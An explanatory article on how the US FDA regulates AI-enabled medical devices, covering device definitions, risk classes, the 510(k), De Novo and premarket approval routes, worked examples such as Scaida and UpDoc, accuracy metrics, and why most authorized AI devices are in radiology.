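# How the US Food and Drug Administration Oversees AI-Enabled Medical Devices, for People and for Animals

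## What is an AI-enabled medical device, and what power does the FDA have over it?

An AI-enabled medical device is a medical device with at least one software function that uses artificial intelligence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency responsible for drugs, medical devices and much of the US food supply, regulates these products under the same statute as pacemakers and surgical instruments. The first reached the market in 1995. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, put the total at about 1,450 in June 2026. By September, the FDA's public list included about 1,600, most of them tools for reading medical images.

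Scaida BrainCT-ICH is a fairly typical AI-enabled medical device. The Canadian company mlHealth 360 designed it to look for intracranial hemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) on CT scans of the head. The documents the FDA (2025) released with its decision on the product describe a narrow task. A hospital's worklist program, which holds the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist, sends each head scan to Scaida. The software labels the scan as either a suspected bleed or no suspected bleed, and the worklist program alerts a radiologist to the suspected bleeds. Scaida has no screen of its own and does not identify the kind of bleed. Scans it does not flag stay in the queue for a radiologist to read as usual.

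The software counts as AI because it learned to recognize blood from example images. Scaida uses deep learning, a form of machine learning that finds patterns with a network of many layers. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms defines machine learning as a set of techniques for training algorithms to improve at a task using data.

### The legal definition

In the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, Congress defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant "or other similar or related article" that is recognized in an official drug compendium, is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or is intended to affect the structure or function of the body. Unlike a drug, a device must also achieve its main purpose without chemical action in or on the body and without being metabolized.

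The definition's list of articles does not mention software, but its closing sentence excludes certain software functions, which implies that other software is included. Congress also used the phrase "man or other animals" for both diagnosis and effects on the body. A program for detecting bleeding in a dog's skull is therefore a device, just as Scaida is, although the FDA does not require review of animal devices before sale.

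Much then depends on what a product is for, which regulators call its intended use. *Meaning of intended uses*, a regulation in the government's online code (the eCFR), defines this as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from their statements, the product's design or the circumstances in which they distribute it, so a maker cannot settle the question just by not stating a use.

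mlHealth 360 states that its Scaida software helps radiologists decide which scans to open first, is for patients aged 22 and over, and is not for diagnosis. This intended use makes it radiological computer aided triage and notification software. The FDA's rule for this category, in the eCFR, covers only software that leaves every case in the reading queue and does not point to a particular spot on the image. If the company added an outline around each suspected bleed, the product would no longer fit the category, even if the underlying network were identical. Its likeliest new category, software for detection and diagnosis, requires test results showing that clinicians perform better with the tool's help. For triage software, the maker has to show effective triage, for instance that radiologists reach urgent scans sooner.

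Scaida is also an example of software as a medical device, because it serves a medical purpose without being part of any hardware device. Software in a medical device is integral to a physical machine, such as an algorithm built into a CT scanner to run it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA's authority covers both kinds.

### Three classes of risk

Congress created three device classes in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, and the FDA requires more of makers in each higher class. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, elastic bandages and exam gloves. Class II covers moderate-risk products, including dialysis equipment, many catheters and most AI-enabled devices. Class III covers the highest-risk products, such as mechanical heart valves and implantable infusion pumps.

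Class III is also the default for new types of device. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, a type that nobody sold before the 1976 amendments goes into class III, whatever its actual risk, unless the agency moves it. Triage software was one such type until February 13, 2018, when the agency placed it in class II at a maker's request. The FDA (2020) later wrote that decision into the regulations. The category had existed for more than seven years when Scaida entered it.

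Makers in every class must meet the general controls, unless the FDA has exempted their type of device from a particular one. For a software company the ones that matter day to day are these:

- registering its establishment with the FDA every year
- listing its devices with the agency
- running a quality system, meaning documented procedures for designing, checking and changing the product
- reporting adverse events, such as injuries linked to the device

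Under the quality system, the company must approve and document every change, even those that need no FDA review. The rule behind this duty changed recently. The FDA cited the old Quality System regulation in its November 2025 letter to mlHealth 360. In its March 2026 letter clearing a stroke-flagging tool called Annalise Enterprise, the FDA (2026) cited a new Quality Management System Regulation, with references to the international standard ISO 13485.

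General controls also give the FDA its enforcement powers, which its *General Controls for Medical Devices* describes. The law forbids "adulterated" devices, which include those made in violation of good manufacturing practice, and "misbranded" devices, which include those with false or misleading labeling and those sold without a required clearance. The government can seize products, seek injunctions and prosecute. If a device poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, the FDA can order the maker to warn health professionals. To order a repair, replacement or refund, the agency must also find that the device fell short of the state of the art when it was made, that nobody else's negligence caused the risk, and that a warning alone would not be enough. The FDA can ban a device that is substantially deceptive or that poses an unreasonable and substantial risk that new labeling cannot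 correct.

Class II adds special controls, which the FDA writes separately for each type of device. The controls for triage software require the maker to describe the algorithm and its limitations, test the software on its own, and include enough cases from important patient groups and scanner types to estimate performance in each. The labeling must warn of situations in which the software may fail, such as when image quality is poor. Class III adds premarket approval, for which the maker must provide scientific evidence giving reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

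All of this power applies to the company that makes the tool. The FDA does not approve doctors or hospitals, and Congress has barred it from limiting a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. A radiologist can generally run Scaida on a 19-year-old's scan legally, but if mlHealth 360 advertised it for 19-year-olds, the company would be claiming a use that the FDA has not cleared.

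### Who does what at the agency

The Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) reviews devices for people. An assistant director in its Office of Radiological Health signed the Scaida letter.

CDRH also houses the Digital Health Center of Excellence, which dates from 2020. The center advises the reviewers who make marketing decisions and coordinates digital health policy across the agency. The FDA's *About the Digital Health Center of Excellence* states that the center does not make marketing decisions itself. In February 2026, Orr (2026) reported in *Radiologist Abramson Takes The Reins At Digital Health Center of Excellence* that its new head was Rick Abramson, who had previously worked for the AI imaging firm Annalise.ai.

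A separate body, the Center for Veterinary Medicine, oversees animal devices. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for triage software, Scaida's category, reflects this division by specifying images "of the human body".

### Fixed models and changing models

The FDA built its system around products that change little after sale, but software can keep changing. The agency's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result every time it receives the same input, so a hospital that submits the same head scan twice, a month apart, will get the same answer. An adaptive algorithm, which the FDA's glossary now lists under continual machine learning, has a defined process for learning from new data, so the second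 answer may differ from the first.

At the time, the agency wrote that the AI software it had let onto the market typically contained only locked algorithms. It also conceded that traditional device regulation "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies". Reviewers assess the evidence for a device at one point in time, and if the algorithm later changes itself, that evidence describes an earlier version of the device.

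The maker can still retrain a locked model and release a new version, which may need a new FDA submission unless the change falls under a plan that the agency authorized in advance. Even if the software stays the same, it may become less accurate on new images when a hospital buys new scanners or starts seeing different patients.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Makers report the accuracy of tools like Scaida mainly with three numbers. The table shows an invented group of 100 patients who had head scans, 10 of them with a bleed. I

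| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Software does not flag it | 1 | 80 | 81 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 80 of 90, or about 89%.

A radiologist is likely to ask how often an alert is right, which neither figure measures. Here, 9 of the 19 alerts are right, because even a small error rate among 90 healthy patients produces about as many alerts as the bleeds do.

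The third number is the area under the curve, or AUC. Such software usually computes a score for each scan and flags the scan if the score passes a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more bleeds but also causes more false alarms. The curve plots this trade-off at every possible cutoff, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 100 patients form 900 pairs of one scan with a bleed and one without, so an AUC of 0.926 would mean that the scan with the bleed scores higher in about 833 of them.

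The 0.926 figure is Scaida's own. mlHealth 360 tested the software on 294 existing scans from three US institutions and compared its answers with a reference standard (the answers treated as true) from three neuroradiologists. Sensitivity was 0.867 (95% confidence interval 0.811 to 0.908) and specificity was 0.887 (0.812 to 0.934). The intervals express the uncertainty of a sample this size. The company had set itself the target of keeping both lower ends above 0.80, and narrowly met it.

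The company called its mix of cases "balanced", but 63.9% of the scans showed a bleed, far more than a hospital would normally see. Based on the published percentages, the software caught 163 of 188 bleeds and raised 12 false alarms, so about 93% of its alerts were right. For the patients in the table, sensitivity and specificity were nearly the same, but less than half of the alerts were right because bleeds were less common in that group.

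### Cleared, approved, authorized

Scaida is "FDA cleared". A news story that called it "FDA approved" would be wrong, and the mistake is common enough that the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact published a consumer guide to the agency's vocabulary. Each word belongs to a route to market:

- In a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale, and the FDA *clears* it.
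- In a De Novo request, the maker presents a new type of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate, and the FDA *grants* the request, creating a category that later devices can use.
- In a premarket approval application, the maker of a high-risk device must show from that device's own evidence that it is safe and effective, and the FDA *approves* it.

"Authorized" is the general word for all three, although the FDA also uses it for emergency permissions during events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. "Registered" means only that a company has registered its establishment and listed its products with the FDA. The agency warns that the resulting database entry does not denote approval, clearance or authorization. The FDA does not issue registration certificates, so any that a seller displays, with or without the FDA logo, did not come from the agency.

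## How does an AI device get FDA permission to be sold?

Nearly every AI-enabled device reaches the US market through a 510(k), and this has stayed true through years of rapid growth. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices from 1995 to 2023. In *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, Lenz (2025) counted the routes on the FDA's list after its July 2025 update. For the most recent count, *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), the technology vendor IntuitionLabs sorted the list by submission number.

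| Count | Devices | 510(k) | De Novo | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, 1995 to 2023 | 691 | 668 (96.7%) | 20 (2.9%) | 3 (0.4%) |
| Lenz, list of July 2025 | 1,247 | 1,195 (95.8%) | 36 (2.9%) | 16 (1.3%) |
| IntuitionLabs, list of September 5, 2026 | 1,614 | 1,553 (96.2%) | 40 (2.5%) | 21 (1.3%) |

All three counts rely on the FDA's list, which is incomplete. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries and device classifications. This method can miss a device whose maker does not mention AI.

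### A 510(k), step by step

A company can consult the FDA through a Q-submission before it applies to sell a device. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* recommends this step when the right predicate is unclear. The company can find out whether the FDA agrees with its proposed predicate and device class, and what testing the agency is likely to expect.

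Next the company chooses a predicate. The choice largely determines the new device's category, the special controls that apply and the level of safety and effectiveness it must match. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined 168 AI devices from 2024, of which 159 came through 510(k)s. Makers usually chose recent predicates, with a median of 2.2 years on the market. About four in five relied on a single predicate. About a third also cited reference devices, which support a technical comparison but cannot establish equivalence alone.

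The predicate does not have to use AI. Of the 141 different predicates in the study, 50 were not on the FDA's AI list. The sample is incomplete because the researchers used the list in May 2025, before the July update. Lenz later counted 253 AI devices from 2024.

The FDA then applies the test of substantial equivalence, which works roughly like this:

1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, it is not substantially equivalent.
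2. Does it have the same technological characteristics? If so, it is substantially equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, it is not substantially equivalent.
4. If they do not, do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

The third question allows some differences in technology. Suppose a competitor flagged brain bleeds with a different kind of neural network from Scaida's. Reviewers would still want to know how many bleeds it misses and how many false alarms it raises, and the competitor could answer with test results. But if the software kept learning from each hospital's scans, reviewers would also have to ask whether it stays accurate as it changes, which is not a question they face with a locked predicate.

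Regulators distinguish a device's general intended use from its indications for use, which are the specific conditions and patients it is for. A new device can have an extra indication and still have the same intended use, if the FDA accepts that the addition fits within that general use.

The submission can include a description of the device, laboratory tests, clinical studies, software documentation and cybersecurity testing. The requirements depend on the category, and the FDA has separate expectations for performance tests of imaging software. Most AI makers file a "traditional" 510(k), as 137 of the 159 in the 2024 sample did. Another 20 filed a "special" 510(k), a shorter version for certain changes to a company's own device.

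Reviewers often want more information than the first filing contains. They can put the submission on hold while the company provides it, which can take up to 180 days. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k)s within 90 days, not counting time on hold. The median for the AI devices in the 2024 sample was 151 calendar days, including time on hold.

If the FDA finds the device substantially equivalent, it sends a clearance letter and the company can start selling. The agency also publishes the letter, usually with a summary that the company wrote. The FDA acknowledges on its AI list that these summaries leave out most of what a company may submit. If the agency finds the device not substantially equivalent, the company can try again with better data or a different predicate, or take one of the other two routes.

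### UpDoc: an insulin calculator that holds a conversation

UpDoc, an app from a California company of the same name, helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician enters a treatment plan in a web portal, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing or talking to the app. Cloud software applies the clinician's rules, and the app gives the patient the next instructions.

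According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, the agency received the submission on September 29, 2025. The FDA (2025) cleared the app 85 days later, on December 23. The company had chosen d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator from Hygieia, as its predicate. It argued that the two have the same intended use because both work out the next insulin dose for people with type 2 diabetes under a clinician's prescription. The table gives the main points of the company's technical comparison.

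| | UpDoc | d-Nav (predicate) |
|---|---|---|
| Entering data | Keypad, chat, voice or connected device | Keypad or linked glucose meter |
| Symptoms | Can change the dose or lock the app | Not an input |
| Size of dose changes | Set by the clinician's plan; default limit of 20% either way | Proportional to distance from the target; limit of 20% either way, with a higher limit for some increases |
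| Timing of increases | Every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides | At most weekly |
| Insulin products | 14 | 11 |

The company presented voice and chat as additional ways to enter data, and the symptom reports as a safety feature. For example, if a patient reports a symptom the plan does not cover, the app locks and instructs the patient to seek medical attention.

To support the comparison, the company tested the software, its cybersecurity and its usability. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes usability studies with patients and clinicians, which convinced reviewers that people could use the app without making dangerous mistakes. The company did no clinical testing, so the FDA did not base the clearance on measurements of patients' blood glucose.

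Neither public document mentions a language model, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. Both call the part that talks with patients the "UpDoc Agent" without identifying the technology behind it. On June 10, 2026, almost six months after the clearance, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device with generative AI. Two weeks later, UpDoc (2026) announced that it had the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models.

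Innolitics, a consulting firm that helps companies obtain clearances, wrote in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that it could not yet tell whether the announcement referred to the December decision or a newer one. The law firms McGuireWoods and Steptoe later connected it to the December clearance.

Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The same inputs and treatment plan always produce the same instructions, and the company must keep it that way under the plan for future changes that the FDA authorized with the app. This separation helps explain the choice of predicate, because the FDA could compare one dose calculator with another and treat the conversation as a new way to fill in the form.

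Innolitics argues that the main worry with this design is whether the model extracts the right facts from the patient's words, rather than whether it invents a dose. If a patient says her fasting glucose is 108 and the software records 180, the algorithm could follow its rules correctly and still raise her insulin when it should not.

d-Nav does not take spoken entries, so equivalence to it does not show how often this happens. The evidence has to come from UpDoc's own software and usability tests, and the public documents give neither an error rate for speech nor the number of participants. A randomized trial at Stanford had tested an earlier voice-based insulin tool, which Innolitics considers the product's clinical origin, but the company did not cite that trial in its public summary.

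### De Novo: the first device opens a category

A company with no suitable predicate can make a De Novo request after the FDA has rejected its 510(k). Since 2012, it can also make one without first submitting a 510(k) if it concludes that no predicate exists. Either way, it has to show that general controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Reviewers identify the risks and match each one with a measure to reduce it. For a class II device, these measures become the special controls for the whole category.

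IDx-DR was an early example. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, and recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in a year. No doctor has to read the image. The Hospitalist reported that in a clinical study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, IDx-DR gave the right answer for 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of the others.

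The FDA granted the request on April 11, 2018. Its decision file, which Innolitics reproduces, created a category called "retinal diagnostic software device". BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted that later products of the same type could now use 510(k)s, with IDx-DR as the predicate. In November 2022, AEYE Health received 510(k) clearance in the category for software that detects the same level of disease in photographs from one camera model.

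A more recent dental category shows how much a later device can differ from the first. The first device, DentalMonitoring, from a French company, analyzes smartphone pictures of the mouth so that orthodontists can follow a patient's treatment remotely. The FDA received the De Novo request on May 4, 2023, and granted it on May 17, 2024. The law gives the agency 120 days, but this request took 379, close to the median of 372 days for the De Novo devices in the 2024 sample.

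The company had provided four clinical studies. In one, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for DentalMonitoring*, panels of three orthodontists judged the pictures and the company compared their answers with the software's. The results included:

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Plaque or food residue | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Receding gums | 79.9% | 97.4% |
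| Tooth wear | 84.5% | 97.0% |

These figures may make the software look somewhat better than it is. When the software and the panel disagreed, another review by an orthodontist could change the reference answer, turning an apparent error into a correct answer. Cases in which they agreed were not reviewed again, so the procedure could raise the software's measured performance but not lower it.

The FDA named the new category "dental image analyzer" and required makers of later devices in it to file 510(k)s. The category's special controls include clinical data on accuracy, usability testing and a warning that dentists should not rely on the device alone for diagnosis.

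The Danish company 3Shape then used DentalMonitoring as the predicate for its own device, TRIOS Dx. The FDA received the 510(k) for TRIOS Dx on January 12, 2026, and cleared the device 88 days later, on April 10. TRIOS Dx analyzes three-dimensional scans that dental staff take in a clinic. 3Shape wrote that both products process "digital intraoral scans", but in DentalMonitoring's file a "scan" is a set of smartphone pictures, often taken by patients at home.

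3Shape also added tooth decay to the conditions covered. DentalMonitoring does not look for decay between the teeth because its pictures cannot show it. In the summary that Innolitics' *TRIOS Dx (R1)* reproduces, 3Shape argued that its new indication still falls within the same intended use, which it described as helping to diagnose oral health conditions and assess changes in teeth and gums. The FDA accepted this argument.

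3Shape had to produce new evidence. It ran clinical studies of plaque (60 people), receding gums (109), tooth wear (61) and decay on tooth surfaces (34). For decay between the teeth, the summary mentions only bench testing, which is done outside a clinical study. The summary describes the clinical results as "adequate" but doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity.

The FDA also gave TRIOS Dx its own product code, the three-letter label the agency uses to sort devices within a regulation. Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) counted three new codes for AI devices that month, two of which came from 510(k)s that built on earlier De Novo grants.

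Companies that follow with similar devices do not have to wait for the government to update its regulations, which can take years. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the agency had just published orders adding two software categories to the regulations, though it had classified both in December 2023. One category is for analyzing images from swallowable capsule cameras, and the other is for predicting how tissue responds to ablation, a treatment that destroys diseased tissue.

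### Premarket approval

A company seeking premarket approval, the route for class III devices, must submit its own clinical investigations, including the study protocols, the safety and effectiveness results, and any adverse reactions and complications. If UpDoc had needed premarket approval, its maker would almost certainly have had to run a clinical trial.

FDA staff review the application, and the agency generally inspects the company's manufacturing before it decides. For the first device of its kind, the FDA also consults a committee of outside experts, which meets in public and makes a recommendation, but the agency makes the final decision. Once the device is on the market, significant changes to it generally require a further application, called a supplement.

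Premarket approval is the rarest route for AI devices, with 21 of the 1,614 on the September 2026 list. Most AI tools pose moderate risk, and a new type of moderate-risk device can avoid class III through a De Novo request.

### Do chains of predicates let devices drift?

The main objection to the 510(k) is that small differences between devices can add up. A new device resembles its predicate, which resembled an earlier one, and the latest product may have little in common with anything that researchers studied in depth. Pai (2021) warned in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* that such chains quickly make it hard to work out why the FDA considered a particular device equivalent.

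*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, for example, traced the predicates of 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh had 33 earlier devices in its ancestry, over an average of seven generations, and one had 165. These counts are underestimates, because the researchers could not identify the predicates of some ancestors.

Problems can also pass down a chain of predicates, since a device that matches an unsafe or ineffective predicate may be unsafe or ineffective too. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that has been recalled. It also reports criticism that reviewers have used the terms "intended use" and "indications for use" inconsistently, which has helped substantially altered devices pass as equivalent.

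AI devices could form long chains of predicates. Of the 141 predicates that Almarie and colleagues identified, 137 had come through 510(k)s and only four through De Novo requests. Because makers tend to choose predicates that are about two years old, a line of products could gain four or five generations in a decade. But the researchers looked back only one generation, so their study does not show that AI devices already have chains as long as those of surgical mesh.

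A company that bases its application on an earlier device usually has to do more than cite that device. Special controls apply to every device in a category, and many require new performance data. 3Shape could not just reuse DentalMonitoring's results for plaque, and mlHealth 360 had to test Scaida on its own set of head scans. The FDA says that its review of each listed device considers whether the studies suit that device's intended use and technology. New testing makes it much harder for an inaccurate product to reach the market on the strength of an earlier device's results.

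How well this works depends on the category. The dental controls require clinical data on accuracy but set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so reviewers have to judge what is good enough. The requirements for UpDoc's category are much less detailed. The FDA cleared the app under a regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value calculators", originally meant for software that estimates lung function. Innolitics points out that this regulation calls for "performance standards" but lacks the detailed list of special controls found in many newer categories.

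The drift objection is therefore strongest for old or loosely defined categories, and for new indications such as decay between the teeth. It is weaker when a modern De Novo classification sets out specific tests and the later device does much the same job as the earlier one, as with software for diabetic eye disease.

Even after good testing at every step, buyers still lack some information about a device. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI tools that measure plaque in the heart's arteries, notes that clearance does not establish that competing products give comparable measurements, or that patients benefit. If a hospital switches from one cleared tool to another, a patient's plaque measurement could change even though the disease has not.

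The route also affects what companies choose to study. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) lists reliance on predicates among the barriers to rigorous trials. A company that can get clearance in a few months by comparing its device to a predicate and running some performance tests has little commercial reason to spend years testing whether patients do better.

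## Why are three-quarters of authorized AI devices in radiology?

The September 2026 update of the FDA's public list had 1,614 AI-enabled devices, and 1,230 of them (76.2%) were in radiology. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, sorted every entry by specialty and product code. Cardiovascular devices were second with 154, followed by neurology with 73. Twelve of the 18 specialties on the list had ten devices or fewer.

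Some of this imbalance comes from how the FDA sorts devices. Its radiology category also includes software for dentists, cardiologists and obstetricians.

### What the list counts

The FDA calls the list "not a comprehensive resource". Its search for AI terms misses some devices, and others do not appear until the agency publishes their decision summaries. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives a sense of the delay. In October 2023 the list had 691 devices, but the September 2026 version has 807 with decision dates in the same period. The 2023 version therefore lacked about one in seven of the devices now listed for that period.

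The agency has also changed how it finds devices for its list. For the 2024 version, which had 950 devices, it used manufacturers' published materials as well as official records, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. It now relies mainly on official records, so some of the apparent change from year to year may come from the search method rather than the industry.

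Each entry names a lead review panel, one of the medical specialties the FDA sorts devices into. The panel does not show who uses the device. The radiology entries include Videa Dental AI, the fetal ultrasound tool FETOLY and Ligence Heart, which analyzes ultrasound images of the heart. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, note that emergency physicians or neurologists may be the main people who act on a radiology triage tool's alerts.

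The same caution applies to specialties that seem to have no AI. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, found no devices under a psychiatry panel. But Canvas Dx, which helps clinicians diagnose autism in young children, is listed under neurology.

Published totals depend on the version of the list and on how people count the devices. For the end of 2025, both of those studies counted 1,430 devices. RT Medical's *Radiology Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI*, which relays figures from the trade newsletter The Imaging Wire, gave 1,451.

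| Decisions through | All devices | Radiology | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,430 | 1,094 | 76.5% | Lee and Youn |
| December 2025 | 1,451 | 1,104 | 76.1% | RT Medical |
| March 2026 | 1,524 | not given | not given | IntuitionLabs |
| June 2026 | 1,614 | 1,230 | 76.2% | Alshahrani |

Radiology's share is about 76% whether the total is 1,430 or 1,451. The higher total may include some decisions from early 2026. Lee and Youn, who counted 1,430, downloaded the list on March 1 and dropped everything dated after December 31, whereas a simple count of the rows would have kept those entries. Earlier decisions added to the list late do not explain the gap, because the September 2026 list has only 1,433 decisions dated before 2026, three more than Lee and Youn counted.

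### How radiology's share has changed

Radiology did not dominate at first. The earliest device on the list, from 1995, was PAPNET, a system for rechecking Pap smears. Only 42 devices date from before 2016, and 15 of those were in radiology. Laboratory devices made up much of the rest. Growth then accelerated, as these counts from the September 2026 list show:

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
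|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27 | 65 | 80 | 114 | 129 | 162 | 226 | 235 | 335 |

Alshahrani estimated average growth of 35.3% a year over this decade. Growth looks slower in the first half of 2026, with 181 authorizations compared with 176 in the same months of 2025, although the FDA will probably add more. In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), Innolitics counted 86 in the second quarter, down from 91 a year earlier.

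Lee and Youn grouped the 1,430 devices into four periods. The boundaries roughly follow the arrival of deep learning in medical devices, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the emergence of foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

| Specialty | 1995–2015 | 2016–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 15 (35.7%) | 118 (62.1%) | 347 (85.5%) | 614 (77.5%) |
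| Cardiovascular | 4 (9.5%) | 36 (18.9%) | 34 (8.4%) | 62 (7.8%) |
| Neurology | 2 (4.8%) | 12 (6.3%) | 6 (1.5%) | 45 (5.7%) |
| Anesthesiology | 3 (7.1%) | 2 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) | 18 (2.3%) |
| Gastroenterology-urology | 0 | 1 (0.5%) | 4 (1.0%) | 19 (2.4%) |
| Hematology | 6 (14.3%) | 4 (2.1%) | 5 (1.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| All others | 12 (28.6%) | 17 (8.9%) | 7 (1.7%) | 29 (3.7%) |
| Total | 42 | 190 | 406 | 792 |
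| Concentration index | 0.181 | 0.427 | 0.738 | 0.612 |

The last row is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. Lee and Youn applied it to specialties. To calculate it, one squares each specialty's share and adds the results. If a single specialty had every device, the index would be 1, and if ten specialties had equal shares, it would be 0.1. For 2023 to 2025 the largest terms are:

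0.775² + 0.078² + 0.057² + 0.024² + 0.023² ≈ 0.601 + 0.006 + 0.003 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.612

The remaining specialties are too small to change the rounded result. Radiology alone contributes 0.601, so the index is close to the square of radiology's share. Its fall from 0.738 to 0.612 mostly reflects the drop in that share from 85.5% to 77.5% and is not separate evidence that AI is spreading to other fields. The same calculation for all 1,614 devices on the September 2026 list gives 0.593.

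Lee and Youn call the recent drop in radiology's share "measurable diversification" and found it statistically significant. Golshani and Joseph, who analyzed the same number of devices from the same list, saw no sustained downward trend over the past decade. The two analyses differ mainly in their starting point. Alshahrani calculated that radiology had 76.8% of authorizations from January 2023 to June 2026, compared with 75.4% before 2023. Radiology's share was unusually high from 2020 to 2022 and has since returned to about its earlier level.

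Some other specialties are growing quickly from a low base. Neurology had six devices authorized in 2020–2022 and 53 since then, mostly systems for guiding surgery and software for analyzing brain waves and sleep. Gastroenterology-urology rose from four to 22, of which 16 are for finding polyps during colonoscopies. Anesthesiology rose from three to 22, half of them home tests for sleep apnea.

Monthly figures can make the shift look more dramatic. Radiology had 79% of authorizations (19 of 24) in Innolitics' *March 2026* (2026) and 56% (15 of 27) in its April report. But the March report covered only standalone software, while the April report also included nine hardware or laboratory systems. With about 25 devices a month, five more or fewer in radiology changes its share by 20 percentage points. Over the first half of 2026, radiology had 135 of the 181 devices on the FDA's list, or 75%.

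Lee and Youn also found that 93.0% of devices from large companies founded before 2000 were in radiology, compared with 71.8% for start-ups and 64.4% for other small and medium-sized firms. After adjusting for period, the odds of a device being outside radiology were about five times as high for start-ups as for large established companies. Technology companies had the lowest radiology share, 23.1%, but that figure is based on only 13 devices from five firms.

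The difference between start-ups and large companies did not change significantly over time. Lee and Youn suggest that the recent spread into other fields may reflect the arrival of more start-ups rather than a change in what start-ups do. They classified many of the smaller companies by founding year and name, so some may be in the wrong group.

### What the radiology devices do

Nearly a third of the radiology entries are imaging equipment with built-in AI rather than separate AI programs. Alshahrani counted 399 entries under product codes for equipment such as ultrasound machines, CT scanners and MRI scanners. Seven large manufacturers, led by GE HealthCare and Siemens Healthineers, had 288 of them. The AI typically helps reconstruct images from raw signals. It may also reduce noise, position the patient or take measurements, but it usually does not produce a diagnosis.

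Another large group is software that processes finished images. The most common product code on the list is QIH, for "automated radiological image processing software", with 305 entries. An older code for image-processing systems, LLZ, has 161. Neither code is limited to one part of the body. In April 2026 alone, Innolitics found QIH devices for dental X-rays, feeding-tube placement and scans of ovarian follicles.

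Much of this software takes measurements. *Comp2Comp* (2026) describes two cleared programs that measure the abdominal aorta and bone density on CT scans. Their use is "opportunistic", meaning a hospital can run them on scans that doctors ordered for another reason.

The devices that most resemble a second reader fall into four types, all with names that begin with "computer-aided":

- Detection (CADe) marks places on an image that may be abnormal. According to *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, it usually does this with a heat map or marker.
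- Diagnosis (CADx) assesses a finding, for example by estimating how likely a breast lesion is to be cancer.
- Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) does both. One product code in this group, as *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* notes, covers software for "lesions suspicious for cancer".
- Triage (CADt) flags a scan so that someone looks at it sooner. Scaida, the software for brain bleeds, is a CADt device.

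Product codes give a rough idea of how common these are. Imaging equipment and the two image-processing codes account for 865 entries, about 70% of the radiology total. The remaining 30% or so covers all four types of computer-aided software, radiation therapy planning, and everything else. QAS, the main code for triage, has 86 entries, or 7%.

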